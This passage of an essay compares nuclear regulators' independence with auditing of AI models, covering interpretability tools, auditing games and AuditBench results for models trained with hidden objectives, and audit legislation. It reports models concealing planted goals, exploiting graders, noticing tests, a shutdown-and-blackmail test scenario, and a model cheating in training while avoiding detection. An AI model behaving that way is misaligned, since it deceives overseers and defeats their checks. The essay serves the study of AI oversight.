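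In the most recent survey, from May 2026, 1,016 Americans rated possible sources of accurate information about nuclear energy, and the NRC ranked near the top (Bisconti, 2026, *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey*). By then the president had dismissed one of its commissioners, and the White House was reviewing its rules. Most respondents had probably not heard of these changes, though they may have considered them and not been bothered. Only 14% felt very well informed about nuclear energy, and Bisconti notes that the ratings reflect the credibility or expertise that an organisation's name suggests, rather than familiarity with the organisation.

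The other sources rated near the top support that reading, since they included people who work at nuclear plants and the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group. Respondents who knew this might still have trusted the institute's engineers, but such a rating doesn't show whether people can spot a conflict of interest. Bisconti has an interest too, since the survey also offers advice on how to win people over to nuclear power.

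In O'Neill's terms, these polls measure attitudes rather than judgements. Somebody may distrust bank managers in general and still trust a particular one for good reasons. A person deciding whether to believe an NRC report needs to know whether the agency was honest and competent in that case, and polls are little help with that.

Polls about who should test AI models have the same weakness. Few respondents can know what METR or the UK's AI Security Institute has done, so their answers probably depend on words such as "independent", "government" and "company". Such polls can indicate which type of examiner the public would initially trust, but they are poor evidence about which type would deserve that trust.

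Trust in Japan's regulators is harder to measure than support for nuclear power. Somebody may think the NRA honest and still oppose restarting a reactor. At the Columbia meeting that Bowen and Ponangi summarise, one former US official said that the Japanese public lost confidence in nuclear power because of the accident and because it saw the regulator as weak. Another pointed out that even with new institutions, Japan took years to restart a quarter of the reactors that had been running at the start of 2011. But slow restarts also reflect stricter rules, lawsuits and local politics. Better evidence of distrust is that politicians and private citizens refused to rely on each other's investigations after the accident.

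### Votes that outsiders can read

Most people cannot check a calculation of how a reactor would behave in an earthquake, but they can follow an argument between two people who have checked it, especially if both have to put their reasons in writing. The NRC's commissioners traditionally explained their votes on each issue in writing, which one of the former officials at Columbia called a real strength of the agency. Readers could see whether the vote had split along party lines, what the dissenters were worried about, and whether the majority had an answer.

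Under the White House review that began in 2025, outsiders see much less of how the NRC makes a rule. According to Greenwald (2026), the NRC no longer publishes the staff drafts sent to the commissioners or the commissioners' votes on them, for either proposed or final rules. The public gets only the proposed rule and the final one. Another former official at Columbia thought the government might treat the votes as internal deliberations, in which case people could have to wait 20 or 25 years to request them.

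The secrecy damages the NRC's credibility even if the White House never weakens a rule, because readers cannot tell which rules the commissioners accepted under pressure. Greenwald's organisation wants more nuclear power and faster licensing but objects to the secrecy, arguing that an NRC licence is valuable to the industry only while people believe in it. There is still a case for some privacy, since officials may speak more frankly and change their minds more easily when nobody is watching.

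The NRC is still more open than the Energy Department, which is now authorising test reactors itself. One of the Columbia participants noted that anyone can look up an application on the NRC's website and read the company's reports and the staff's comments on them. The department publishes nothing equivalent.

Publishing documents is not enough if people outside the profession can't use them. O'Neill's example is the consent form that patients sign before treatment. The form is so long and technical that it doesn't inform the patient, though it protects the doctor from a lawsuit. A short, honest explanation might earn the doctor more trust. Simple summaries are easier to read but can hide important differences. A school league table, for example, counts a good mark in any subject the same. The NRC's colour grades have a similar weakness, since Davis-Besse was graded green while acid was corroding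 its reactor lid.

O'Neill pointed out that governments had spent two or three decades adding audits and targets while polls generally showed trust falling. Some of that decline may have been deserved. O'Neill's explanation is that many of these systems, even where they improved conduct, gave ordinary people no evidence they could use. The remedy could not be "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters", because the public, like the experts, needs evidence.

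### Meetings with an arranged audience

NISA's public meetings came close to the arrangement that O'Neill warned against. In July 2011 two power companies, Chubu Electric and Shikoku Electric, disclosed that NISA officials had asked them to bring local people to meetings in 2006 and 2007 and get them to speak, so that opponents would not dominate. The meetings were about plans to burn plutonium fuel at the companies' plants. Chubu said it had encouraged people to attend but had refused to plant questions.

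At an open meeting, residents without technical training can see whether officials have answers to hostile questions and what their neighbours think. Filling the seats with supporters makes both observations unreliable. The companies gained from these meetings, but their regulator, NISA, had asked for supporters to attend, so a resident who learned of the request had reason to doubt NISA's other assurances too, including any that were true.

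The ten-year review says that the way NISA and TEPCO described the damage to the reactor cores during the accident itself also added to people's anxiety and distrust. The government's chief spokesman, Yukio Edano, repeatedly said that the radiation would have "no immediate effect". According to the review, this was accurate, but it did not calm people, who presumably also wanted to know about later effects.

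### Four inquiries into one accident

By the end of 2011, four bodies were investigating the Fukushima accident, and the Atomic Energy Society of Japan later published a fifth report. *Lessons From Fukushima* compares the first four investigations and finds that the people who set up each one expected the others to be biased.

The cabinet's inquiry came first, in May 2011. Opposition politicians objected that the government would be investigating itself. The Liberal Democratic Party, which had governed Japan when the reactors were built, also feared that the new government would use the inquiry to blame its predecessors. It joined other parties in pushing for the parliamentary inquiry, NAIIC, the first of its kind in post-war Japan.

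The journalist Yoichi Funabashi trusted neither the government nor parliament to investigate the Fukushima accident, so he set up a private inquiry. It took no donations from anyone directly involved in the accident. It also avoided working with a university, because the power companies gave universities so much money. TEPCO's executives refused to talk to the inquiry.

TEPCO ran the fourth inquiry itself, with eight of its own employees. To reassure the public, it hired a panel of outside experts to verify their work. The panel's chairman, Genki Yagawa, attended none of the hundreds of interviews and later admitted that the panel had no authority over the company. He said he had talked to TEPCO's people and found them "not the kind of people who lie". TEPCO's report largely excused the company. The panel, which TEPCO had chosen and which saw only what TEPCO chose to show it, did nothing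 for the report's credibility, and after a public outcry TEPCO abandoned many of its conclusions about responsibility.

The inquiries also differed in how open they were. Yotaro Hatamura, the chairman of the cabinet's inquiry, held his hearings in private because he thought witnesses would reveal more. NAIIC held most of its hearings in public, with exceptions for some key witnesses. Both found out a great deal, so neither approach is obviously better for getting at the truth. Public hearings are better for credibility, because viewers can judge for themselves when a witness avoids a question.

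All this duplication was expensive and a symptom of how little trust remained. But because three inquiries with different sponsors and political motives agreed that the plant had been badly prepared and the regulators weak, someone who suspected any one of them of bias could still believe what all three had found. The inquiries were less separate than they looked, though. The private inquiry took much of its technical account from the cabinet's interim report, and Kiyoshi Kurokawa briefly led the private inquiry before moving to NAIIC.

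Their disagreements were informative too. The cabinet's inquiry concluded that the tsunami had knocked out the cooling equipment, and TEPCO was certain of it. NAIIC thought the earthquake might already have damaged Unit 1. TEPCO had an interest in blaming the tsunami, which it could call unforeseeable. Radiation still prevented anyone from inspecting the equipment. Comparing the reports showed that the question was still open, which readers would not have learned from TEPCO's report alone.

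### What a pass is worth to someone who doubts the auditor

An invented example shows how much doubts about an auditor can matter. Suppose 20 of every 100 AI models of some type have a hidden harmful goal, and an audit catches 80% of those and correctly passes 95% of the rest. The audit passes 4 models with the goal and 76 without it, so a model that passes has a 5% chance of having the goal.

Now suppose people think there is an even chance that the auditor is a fraud who passes everything. Or suppose they are sure the auditor is honest, but the audit catches only 20% of hidden goals.

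| What people believe about the auditor | Models with the goal that pass (of 20) | Sound models that pass (of 80) | Chance of the goal after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, catches 80% | 4 | 76 | 5% |
| Even chance of passing everything | 12 (on average) | 78 (on average) | 13% |
| Honest, catches 20% | 16 | 76 | 17% |

Serious suspicion makes a good audit much less reassuring, but the honest auditor with poor methods provides the least reassurance. If people trusted that auditor because it was independent and assumed that its methods worked, they would put the danger at 5% when it was 17%. People made the same mistake about the Hamaoka figure.

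Unlike a pass, a single failing grade proves to doubters that the auditor is not a fraud who passes every model. They should then put the chance of a hidden goal at 80%, the same as if they had trusted the auditor from the start. Regulators and auditors are therefore easiest to believe when their findings are unwelcome to the company.

A long series of passes therefore makes an auditor look worse. An honest auditor in the first row would pass about 80% of models, and would pass ten unrelated models in a row only about 11% of the time. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the auditor was a fraud should think it about 90% likely after ten straight passes. If only one model in 100 had a hidden goal, an honest auditor would often pass ten in a row, and the estimated chance of fraud should rise only to about 64%. But the public does not know how common hidden goals are, so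 it cannot easily distinguish a lenient auditor from an honest one with nothing to report.

An auditor could escape this problem without waiting for a dangerous model by letting outsiders test it on models with planted goals and publish how many it found. The results would give people evidence of its skill as well as its honesty. Publishing disagreements with developers also helps. METR's criticism of Anthropic should make a sceptical reader somewhat more willing to believe METR when it agrees with the company.

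## What an examination of a model's internals can establish

By the end of 2026, researchers had several tools that an auditor could use to prove its skill at finding planted goals. Most of them turn a model's activations into something a person can read, but none produces a list of the model's goals.

### Reading the activations

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that detects one known idea. A basic example is the "this looks like a test" detector, which researchers build by subtracting one average from another. To build a more elaborate probe, they label thousands of passages, record the model's activations at one layer, train the classifier to separate the two groups, and check it on passages it has not seen. A probe takes little enough computation to run on every conversation. But researchers have to think of the idea first, and the classifier may learn a shortcut, such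 as detecting only fictional companies if every passage labeled as a test in its training set mentions one.

With a sparse autoencoder, nobody has to name the idea in advance. Researchers train a second network to rewrite each activation *x*, a list of several thousand numbers, as a sum of a few patterns from a dictionary of tens of thousands:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *b* is a fixed baseline, each *d* is a pattern, called a feature, and each *f* is that feature's strength. Training rewards the network for rebuilding *x* accurately and penalises it for using many features at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero at any given point in the text. Researchers then collect the passages where a feature is strongest, and a person or another AI model labels the feature by guessing what the passages have in common. Because the label is a guess, a feature labelled "flattery"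 might actually respond to any warm tone.

Steering tests whether a pattern in a model's activations affects its behaviour. The researcher adds the pattern, represented as a direction, to the activations while the model is writing, then compares the answer with the normal one. If adding a direction labelled "flattery" makes the model praise bad essays, the label becomes more believable.

The newest tools describe activations in words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that uses three copies of the model under study. The first stays fixed and supplies the activations. The second, the verbalizer, receives a single activation and writes a short text about it. The third, the reconstructor, reconstructs the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the verbalizer and reconstructor when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the text has to carry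 much of the activation's information.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) that this training does not directly reward the text for being true. In one case, the text wrongly described the passage as including the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". An auditor can catch that mistake by reading the passage, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many explanations and tries to confirm them by other methods. The method also takes a lot of computation. The verbalizer writes hundreds of fragments of text for each activation, so it would have to write millions to cover a conversation of 10,000 fragments.

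### Looking for a planted objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published the best-known test of such tools in March 2025. They trained a model to get high scores from the automatic graders used in training, even by exploiting the graders' mistakes, and to conceal this objective. The objective produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. Four teams that did not know the objective tried to identify it.

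*AuditBench* recounts that three of the four teams succeeded. Those three had the model's weights and its training data, while the fourth could only send prompts and read the answers. The comparison can't isolate the effect of access to the weights, because the fourth team also lacked the training data, which a team could search for documents describing the objective. Four teams are also too few to separate the effect of access from the teams' skill.

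Anthropic later ran a harder version of the test, giving the model to an automated auditor that could not see the training data. This restriction matters because a goal that arises by accident may leave no documents that reveal it. With the method that puts activations into words, the auditor identified the objective only 12% to 15% of the time. Without it, the auditor succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

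*AuditBench* is larger, with 56 models and 14 planted behaviours. For example, one model quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The researchers started from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. They trained some copies on 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour and others on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with ordinary ones, and then trained all the copies not to confess to it.

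The investigator was another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right.

| Extra tool | Uses the model's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, chat only | No | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing the openings | No | 58.0% |
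| Having the model write the user's side of a conversation, with a helper | No | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it, with a helper | No | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The best tools did not use internals. Steering models towards honesty did harm, because they often admitted to faults they did not have and the investigator wasted effort on these. Other tools that used internals helped on the easier models. When the planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, the investigator found it in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting with the model, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with a tool that describes activations in words. It found the behaviour in 15 attempts with each of two tools that did not use internals.

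These results weaken the argument that auditors must have the weights, but they do not show that a public chat window is enough. An ordinary customer of a closed model often cannot make it continue raw text or write the user's messages, so an auditor would still need the developer's cooperation. *AuditBench* also cites an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. In addition, the investigator often used its tools badly, and it never tried the basic text-continuation tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. A stronger investigator, or a patient human, might learn more from the internals.

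The training method mattered at least as much as the choice of tool. The average success rate was 51.3% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, but 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and had been explicitly penalised for confessing. Nobody knows which group a naturally misaligned model would resemble, or therefore which success rate to assume for a real audit.

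The scoring is also generous. An auditor that published ten accusations, nine of them wrong, would badly damage its own reputation and the developer's. All 56 models have something to find, so these success rates don't measure how often an investigator would accuse a sound model.

### How developers use internals on their own models

Anthropic used the method of turning activations into words when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and learns something it could use to blackmail the engineer. In some runs where the model neither blackmailed anyone nor mentioned a test, the text produced from its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

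Anthropic found signs of this unspoken suspicion 16% of the time in a test of destructive actions during coding and on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations whose users had agreed to let Anthropic train on them. The low rate in real conversations is a reason to trust the tool, because a verbalizer that produced text about tests regardless of its input would presumably have done so there too. The finding also weakens confidence in the tests, since good behaviour in them may partly reflect the suspicion.

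Two other findings were more like accident investigations. When Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the text from its activations referred to avoiding detection. When an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, the method helped researchers find the training data responsible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies from the Opus 4.6 audit with independent methods, so the case studies are stronger evidence than the explanations alone.

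For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand completely how a model works by breaking it into parts and describing how they interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that over the past year the team turned towards research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. The team now concentrates on catching misbehaviour that a model does not mention and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. A team at Google DeepMind had already made a similar change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025) describes its move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" and towards solving practical problems.

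One reason for the change is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less informative for monitoring than that of an earlier model. If less of the work appears in the text, an examiner has to rely more on the activations. But because the two teams have moved away from aiming for complete understanding, an auditor cannot expect a full account of a model's goals any time soon.

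The developers' safety arguments reflect this. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic claims that severe misalignment that is unknown to the company and affects all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Besides tests of its current models, it cites a review of how it trained them, experience with earlier models, and experiments with deliberately bad training. One limitation it lists is that models may notice tests more often than it believes.

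By then Anthropic had also become less certain about the risk of catastrophe from misalignment. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rates that risk "low" rather than "very low", and refers readers to the August report for the change. The company raised its estimate because of what the models had done in a series of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Examining their internals beforehand had not given it enough warning to raise the estimate sooner.

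Outsiders mostly see the documents that companies publish. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, assessed how far readers could verify Anthropic's reporting and compared it with OpenAI's and Google's, but did not evaluate the models directly. Such a review can show that a company left out a number, but it cannot show that a published number is wrong.

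### What a clean result leaves open

An examiner can more easily establish that something is present in a model than that it is absent. Suppose a model deletes a file it was told to keep. The examiner can check which features were active at that moment, suppress one, and see whether the model still deletes the file. If it does not, and suppressing other features makes no difference, the examiner has decent evidence that the first feature caused the deletion. Showing that the model has no hidden aim is harder, because that claim covers every situation the model might meet, including ones the examiner never thought of.

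A high catch rate on planted goals would help, but planted goals may be unusually easy to find. *AuditBench* warns that researchers generally add them in a short burst of extra training, which changes a small and readable part of the model. A goal that emerged gradually over months of ordinary training might be spread more widely. However, planted goals could also be harder to find, because the models that have them were specially trained to conceal their behaviour, and a model whose goal emerged naturally might not be hiding anything.

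The tools can also find things that aren't there. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many places in the brain without allowing for chance results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that probes, sparse autoencoders and other methods can produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

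This could mislead an auditor. Suppose the auditor compares a suspect model with a normal one on 50,000 features, and flags any difference that would occur by chance only 1% of the time. Even if the two models do not differ, the auditor will flag about 500 features, and a few will probably have alarming labels. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives and state how uncertain it is. An auditor could at least run the same analysis on a random network and report the results.

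Researchers still disagree about which parts of a model to examine. Many adopted sparse autoencoders because single neurons, the model's basic units, seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread the evidence and that people can now understand most neurons directly, even in very large models, though he calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, audits should become easier, but an auditor who understood every neuron would still have to work out what they do together.

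### What each level of access allows

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four "AI Assurance Levels" by how much confidence each can justify. The table gives the main access to the model at each level and when, as of January 2026, they expected it to become possible.

| Level | Access to the model | What the auditor can do | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Prompts and answers from several versions, including written reasoning | Run private tests for dangerous abilities over weeks or a few months | Already possible |
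| 2, moderate | Partial access to key systems, samples of training logs, power to remove safeguards | Repeat some of the company's tests; use internals to look for deliberate underperformance | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3, high | Weights and activations of all models, training data, computing records | Study internals comprehensively; watch for undisclosed training | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
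| 4, very high | Tamper-evident records of the company's whole infrastructure | Send in several separate teams, inspect without notice, detect active deception | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The top two levels are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, and the dates for them depended on large investments starting soon. A full interpretability audit belongs at the third level, so for now an outside auditor can at best use internals to answer particular questions as part of a second-level audit.

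At the lower two levels, an auditor may catch honest mistakes but is less likely to catch fraud. Chubu Electric exploited the same weakness at Hamaoka, where the regulator never saw the waves the company rejected. A second-level auditor could use a statistical signature to check that the audited model matches the one in public use, which would prevent the crudest substitution. But the auditor would not see every version the developer tried, and the developer may also run more powerful models only internally.

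### Where the comparison with reactors holds

Reactor physics is settled, but there is no agreed way to measure a model's goals, and two competent auditors might disagree about whether they had found a hidden aim. An AI examiner would therefore have no defensible threshold for licensing models based on their internals, which weakens the case for giving it a licensing power like the NRC's. Because so much depends on judgement, there is a stronger case for using more than one examiner and for choosing examiners who gain nothing from a favourable finding.

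Much of what went wrong in nuclear regulation, though, involved questions that physics had not settled. TEPCO and the seismologists disagreed about whether a great earthquake could occur off Fukushima, and nobody could predict the exact waves at Hamaoka. These disputes are the most useful part of the nuclear record for AI auditors because the regulators had to judge a rare event from models and incomplete evidence, which is closer to the problem an AI auditor faces.

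Time is a bigger obstacle. Reactors run for decades, so a regulator can learn from one plant's faults and apply the lessons to others. At Hamaoka, the regulator accepted Chubu's earthquake figure about nine years after the company first applied. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The system card for its successor, Mythos 5.1, is dated 1 September, and Anthropic announced the next version on 9 November (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). At that pace, Anthropic would release more than 40 successors during a nine-year review.

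Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because a company may change the model, its instructions or the tools it can use. This weakens the case for a long examination before each release. It favours examiners who stay with a company continuously, somewhat like resident inspectors at a nuclear plant, and who can withdraw a conclusion when the model changes.

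AI models also have an advantage over reactors, because an auditor can copy them. An auditor with the weights can run the same dangerous scenario a thousand times, change one feature, and run it again, which is impossible with a reactor meltdown. Another team with the same weights and settings can repeat the calculation, even if the two teams disagree about what the result means. Independent examination is therefore more practical for a model than for a reactor, provided the developer gives more than one team access.

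People at a nuclear plant react to inspectors, as Chubu's staff did when they rewrote data during the inquiry, but inspectors can bypass them by measuring a steel lid, which corrodes in the same way whether or not anyone is looking. An AI model may itself react to being examined. If its activations represent that it is being tested, its answers may be poor evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time. This weakens any scheme that relies on scheduled behavioural tests and strengthens the case for giving auditors white-box access.

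Auditors also have a reason to keep some of their methods from the developer. If a developer trained a model until it passed a known test, the model might learn to pass without losing the aim the test was meant to detect. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and protect them against gaming. This is hard if the developer's own staff examine the model.

Finally, the companies being examined build many of the tools used to examine them. Anthropic developed the method that puts its models' activations into words, and ten of *AuditBench*'s eleven authors worked at Anthropic or in its research fellowship. An auditor who relies on such tools is in a similar position to NISA, which accepted without checking the tsunami method that the power companies had helped produce.

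So far, the AI researchers have been fairly candid. *AuditBench* reports that white-box tools did worse than cheaper ones, an unwelcome result for a company promoting its interpretability research. But a developer can still choose which tools to improve and which results to publish, so its dominance strengthens the case for outside examiners and also makes their work harder. Anthropic has released the code for its method of translating activations into words, with trained versions for several open models, which outsiders can use to look for errors. They would need Mythos 5.2's weights to train a version for that model.

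## Who should examine AI models' internals

The public cannot check an examiner's findings for itself. In the American and Japanese nuclear industries, examiners who depended on a company for their appointment, money, staff or evidence tended to give way to it, and legal independence from politicians did not prevent this. Their record suggests that anyone setting up an examiner for AI models should remove each of these dependencies instead of relying on a statute that calls the examiner independent.

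### How strong the premises are

The public cannot check the findings of an examination of a model's internals. Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets outside researchers repeat an examination, but most people would still have to trust the researchers' results.

The evidence that dependence compromises examiners is stronger for some kinds of dependence than for others. For appointment and pay, it comes mostly from Gujarat, where auditors made far fewer false reports once the plants no longer chose and paid them. The nuclear cases add little here, since no operator could pick its regulator, and the NRC imposed expensive rules on the companies whose fees funded it. They provide much stronger evidence about the risk of relying on operators for information. FirstEnergy misled the NRC about the reactor lid, TEPCO apparently kept its worst tsunami estimate from NISA for almost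 three years, and Chubu showed the NRA 20 waves out of thousands. The evidence is weakest for staff ties, because studies of officials who move to industry reach conflicting conclusions.

Fixed terms and limits on removing commissioners are meant to restrain presidents and ministers, and the White House's pressure on the NRC since 2025 is a good reason to want them. They did not prevent two mistakes that presidents and ministers didn't cause. NRC commissioners could be removed only for cause when their staff let Davis-Besse keep running, and the NRA's commissioners had fixed terms when the agency accepted Chubu's figure.

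The conclusion also assumes that removing a dependency does more good than harm. This is doubtful for staff, because banning everyone who has worked for a developer would leave few people able to interpret a model's activations. Examiners will always depend on the developer for evidence, since the developer has the model, and the law can only stop the developer from choosing what to hand over. Gujarat's reformers also changed several things at once, so removing only one dependency may achieve little.

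### Objections

This evidence comes from only two countries, which people study mainly because something went wrong. A regulator that depended on its industry for decades without an accident would attract no inquiry, so these cases cannot show how often dependent examiners fail. They are more useful for identifying how such examiners fail.

A wider survey, *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), compared nine auditing systems, nearly all American, in fields from aviation to radio equipment. (Merlin Stein is not the nuclear analyst Adam Stein.) Governments did more of the examining themselves where the risks were severe or uncertain and the evidence was sensitive or expensive to check. The study recorded who does the work but not how well they do it, so it helps only a little in deciding who should examine AI models.

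A more serious objection is that a regulator that spends nine years on an earthquake figure could not keep up with models that change every few months. Brundage and colleagues propose setting the frequency of each check according to what it examines. Auditors would review a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, look again after a training run, release or serious incident, and use software to monitor the model's behaviour continuously. A favourable conclusion would lapse once the model had changed too much.

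This would probably work for safety procedures. Interpretability is harder to speed up because someone has to judge what a pattern of activations means, and the developer's researchers see every version of the model first. Outside examiners could reduce that head start by working inside the company, as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants.

Developers also have good reason to guard their weights, since anyone who steals them has the model, and every examiner with a copy is another target. But examiners don't need their own copies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that they work at the company's offices, on company-issued computers, or in "clean rooms" like those that firms use to study each other's confidential records before a merger. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested secure hardware that protects both the model and the evaluator's tests, though only on small systems.

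A developer that hosts examiners on site could watch their tests or load a different model from the one it uses. The examiners therefore need privacy from the developer and a way to confirm that they have the right weights.

Governments also have their own interests. METI wanted Japan's reactors to run, and President Trump wants more American ones. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which AI models count as "covered" and sets up a process for developers to submit them voluntarily before release, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The NSA knows a lot about hacking, but it also spies on foreign computers, so it might value a model that is dangerously good at hacking.

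According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, the order gave no role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department unit that evaluates models. The newsletter also quotes an argument for government testing, that developers have an economic incentive to "trumpet their capabilities" even when their warnings are sincere. Both worries are reasonable. A government needs to be able to examine models itself, but no agency should be the only one that can.

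### What companies and governments have arranged so far

Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord describes four layers of oversight. A developer sets up controls on its models, an internal team checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and a committee of independent board members receives the reports. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

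The original text had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies each agreed to set up an internal safety team and appoint an outside auditor before the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors start. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

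In July 2026 Illinois passed a law requiring major AI developers to have an independent audit every year. In September California enacted SB 813, which creates a framework for "independent verification organizations" that can assess AI models, and AB 1405, which sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

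The most detailed plan is a federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Six members of the House, three from each party, introduced it on 23 July, and it went to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It would apply to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Those that earned more than $50 million over three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety plans.

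A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the plan was good enough. According to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A private verifier would therefore have to establish facts and also weigh benefits against risks, which is partly a political choice.

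Several of the bill's terms would have helped at Hamaoka. The verifier must send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot edit it first. The verifier must also describe any important limits on its access. If it learns that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to say so. The department can also order another assessment to reproduce the first one's findings.

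The main weakness is that the developer still chooses and pays the verifier. Other terms in the bill change the consequences of a false report. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report faults, including trivial ones. But the bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. This protection might attract more firms to the work, but it would also reduce the legal risk of careless work.

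The official who licenses verifiers would be an under secretary appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, with no fixed term. The Commerce Department promotes American business, so this arrangement resembles NISA's position in METI. The bill provides some outside checks. State attorneys general could request copies of the reports and sue developers that broke the rules, and GAO would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry.

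OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Olney's letter about how regulation could be useful to the railways is a reason to read the bill's terms closely, but OpenAI may simply want rules that also bind its rivals. The idea of licensed verifiers comes largely from Fathom, a non-profit that says it takes no money from corporations.

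Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to have independent evaluators test their most advanced models, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this step if a model is about as safe as one that has already passed, or if they look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The code is voluntary, but signing it is a convenient way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and request access to the model and its source code.

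None of these arrangements plainly requires a developer to give outside auditors white-box access. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier can ask for "systems" and any other information it reasonably needs, which might include weights. But the bill, which defines "model weight", uses the term in connection with theft and public release, not in its rules on access. Under the EU code, access should be adequate for the evaluation, which can include access to activations, but the developer first judges what is adequate. Mascellino and Stan mention no particular kind of access in their accounts of the accord, nor does StateScoop in its account of the state laws.

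Developers could therefore comply with most of these rules by giving auditors documents, interviews and a chance to question the model. That evidence may show whether a company follows its own procedures, but an auditor would struggle to tell from it whether the model has a hidden aim.

### Comparing the candidates

The possible examiners differ in who can dismiss them, who pays them, where their staff come from, who supplies their evidence, and what the public can read.

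| Examiner | Who can dismiss it | Who pays | Where staff come from | Who supplies the evidence | What the public sees | Current examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | The developer | The developer | The developer | The team itself, with full access | Whatever the developer releases | Internal teams under the White House accord |
| Auditor the developer hires | The developer, by changing auditors | The developer | Audit firms, universities, former developer staff | The developer, under a contract or a law | Often a summary or redacted report | Outside auditors under the accord; FRONTIER Act; EU code; probably Illinois and California |
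| Auditor assigned from a pool | The pool's managers | All developers jointly | Same as for hired auditors | The developer, under the pool's rules | Whatever the pool's rules require | None yet |
| Industry body like INPO | Its members together | Its members | Its own staff and people from member companies | Members, in confidence | Very little | None yet |
| Government institute | Ministers | Taxpayers | Direct hires, some from developers | Developers, voluntarily | What the institute publishes, within its agreements | UK AI Security Institute |
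| Regulator with legal powers | Elected leaders, unless the law prevents it | Taxpayers, or developers through compulsory fees | Mostly direct hires | Developers, under legal compulsion | Whatever the law requires | European Commission, under the AI Act |
| Several at once | No single person or company | Several sources | Several sources | Developers, to each examiner separately | Several reports that readers can compare | Partly, where companies and governments both run tests |

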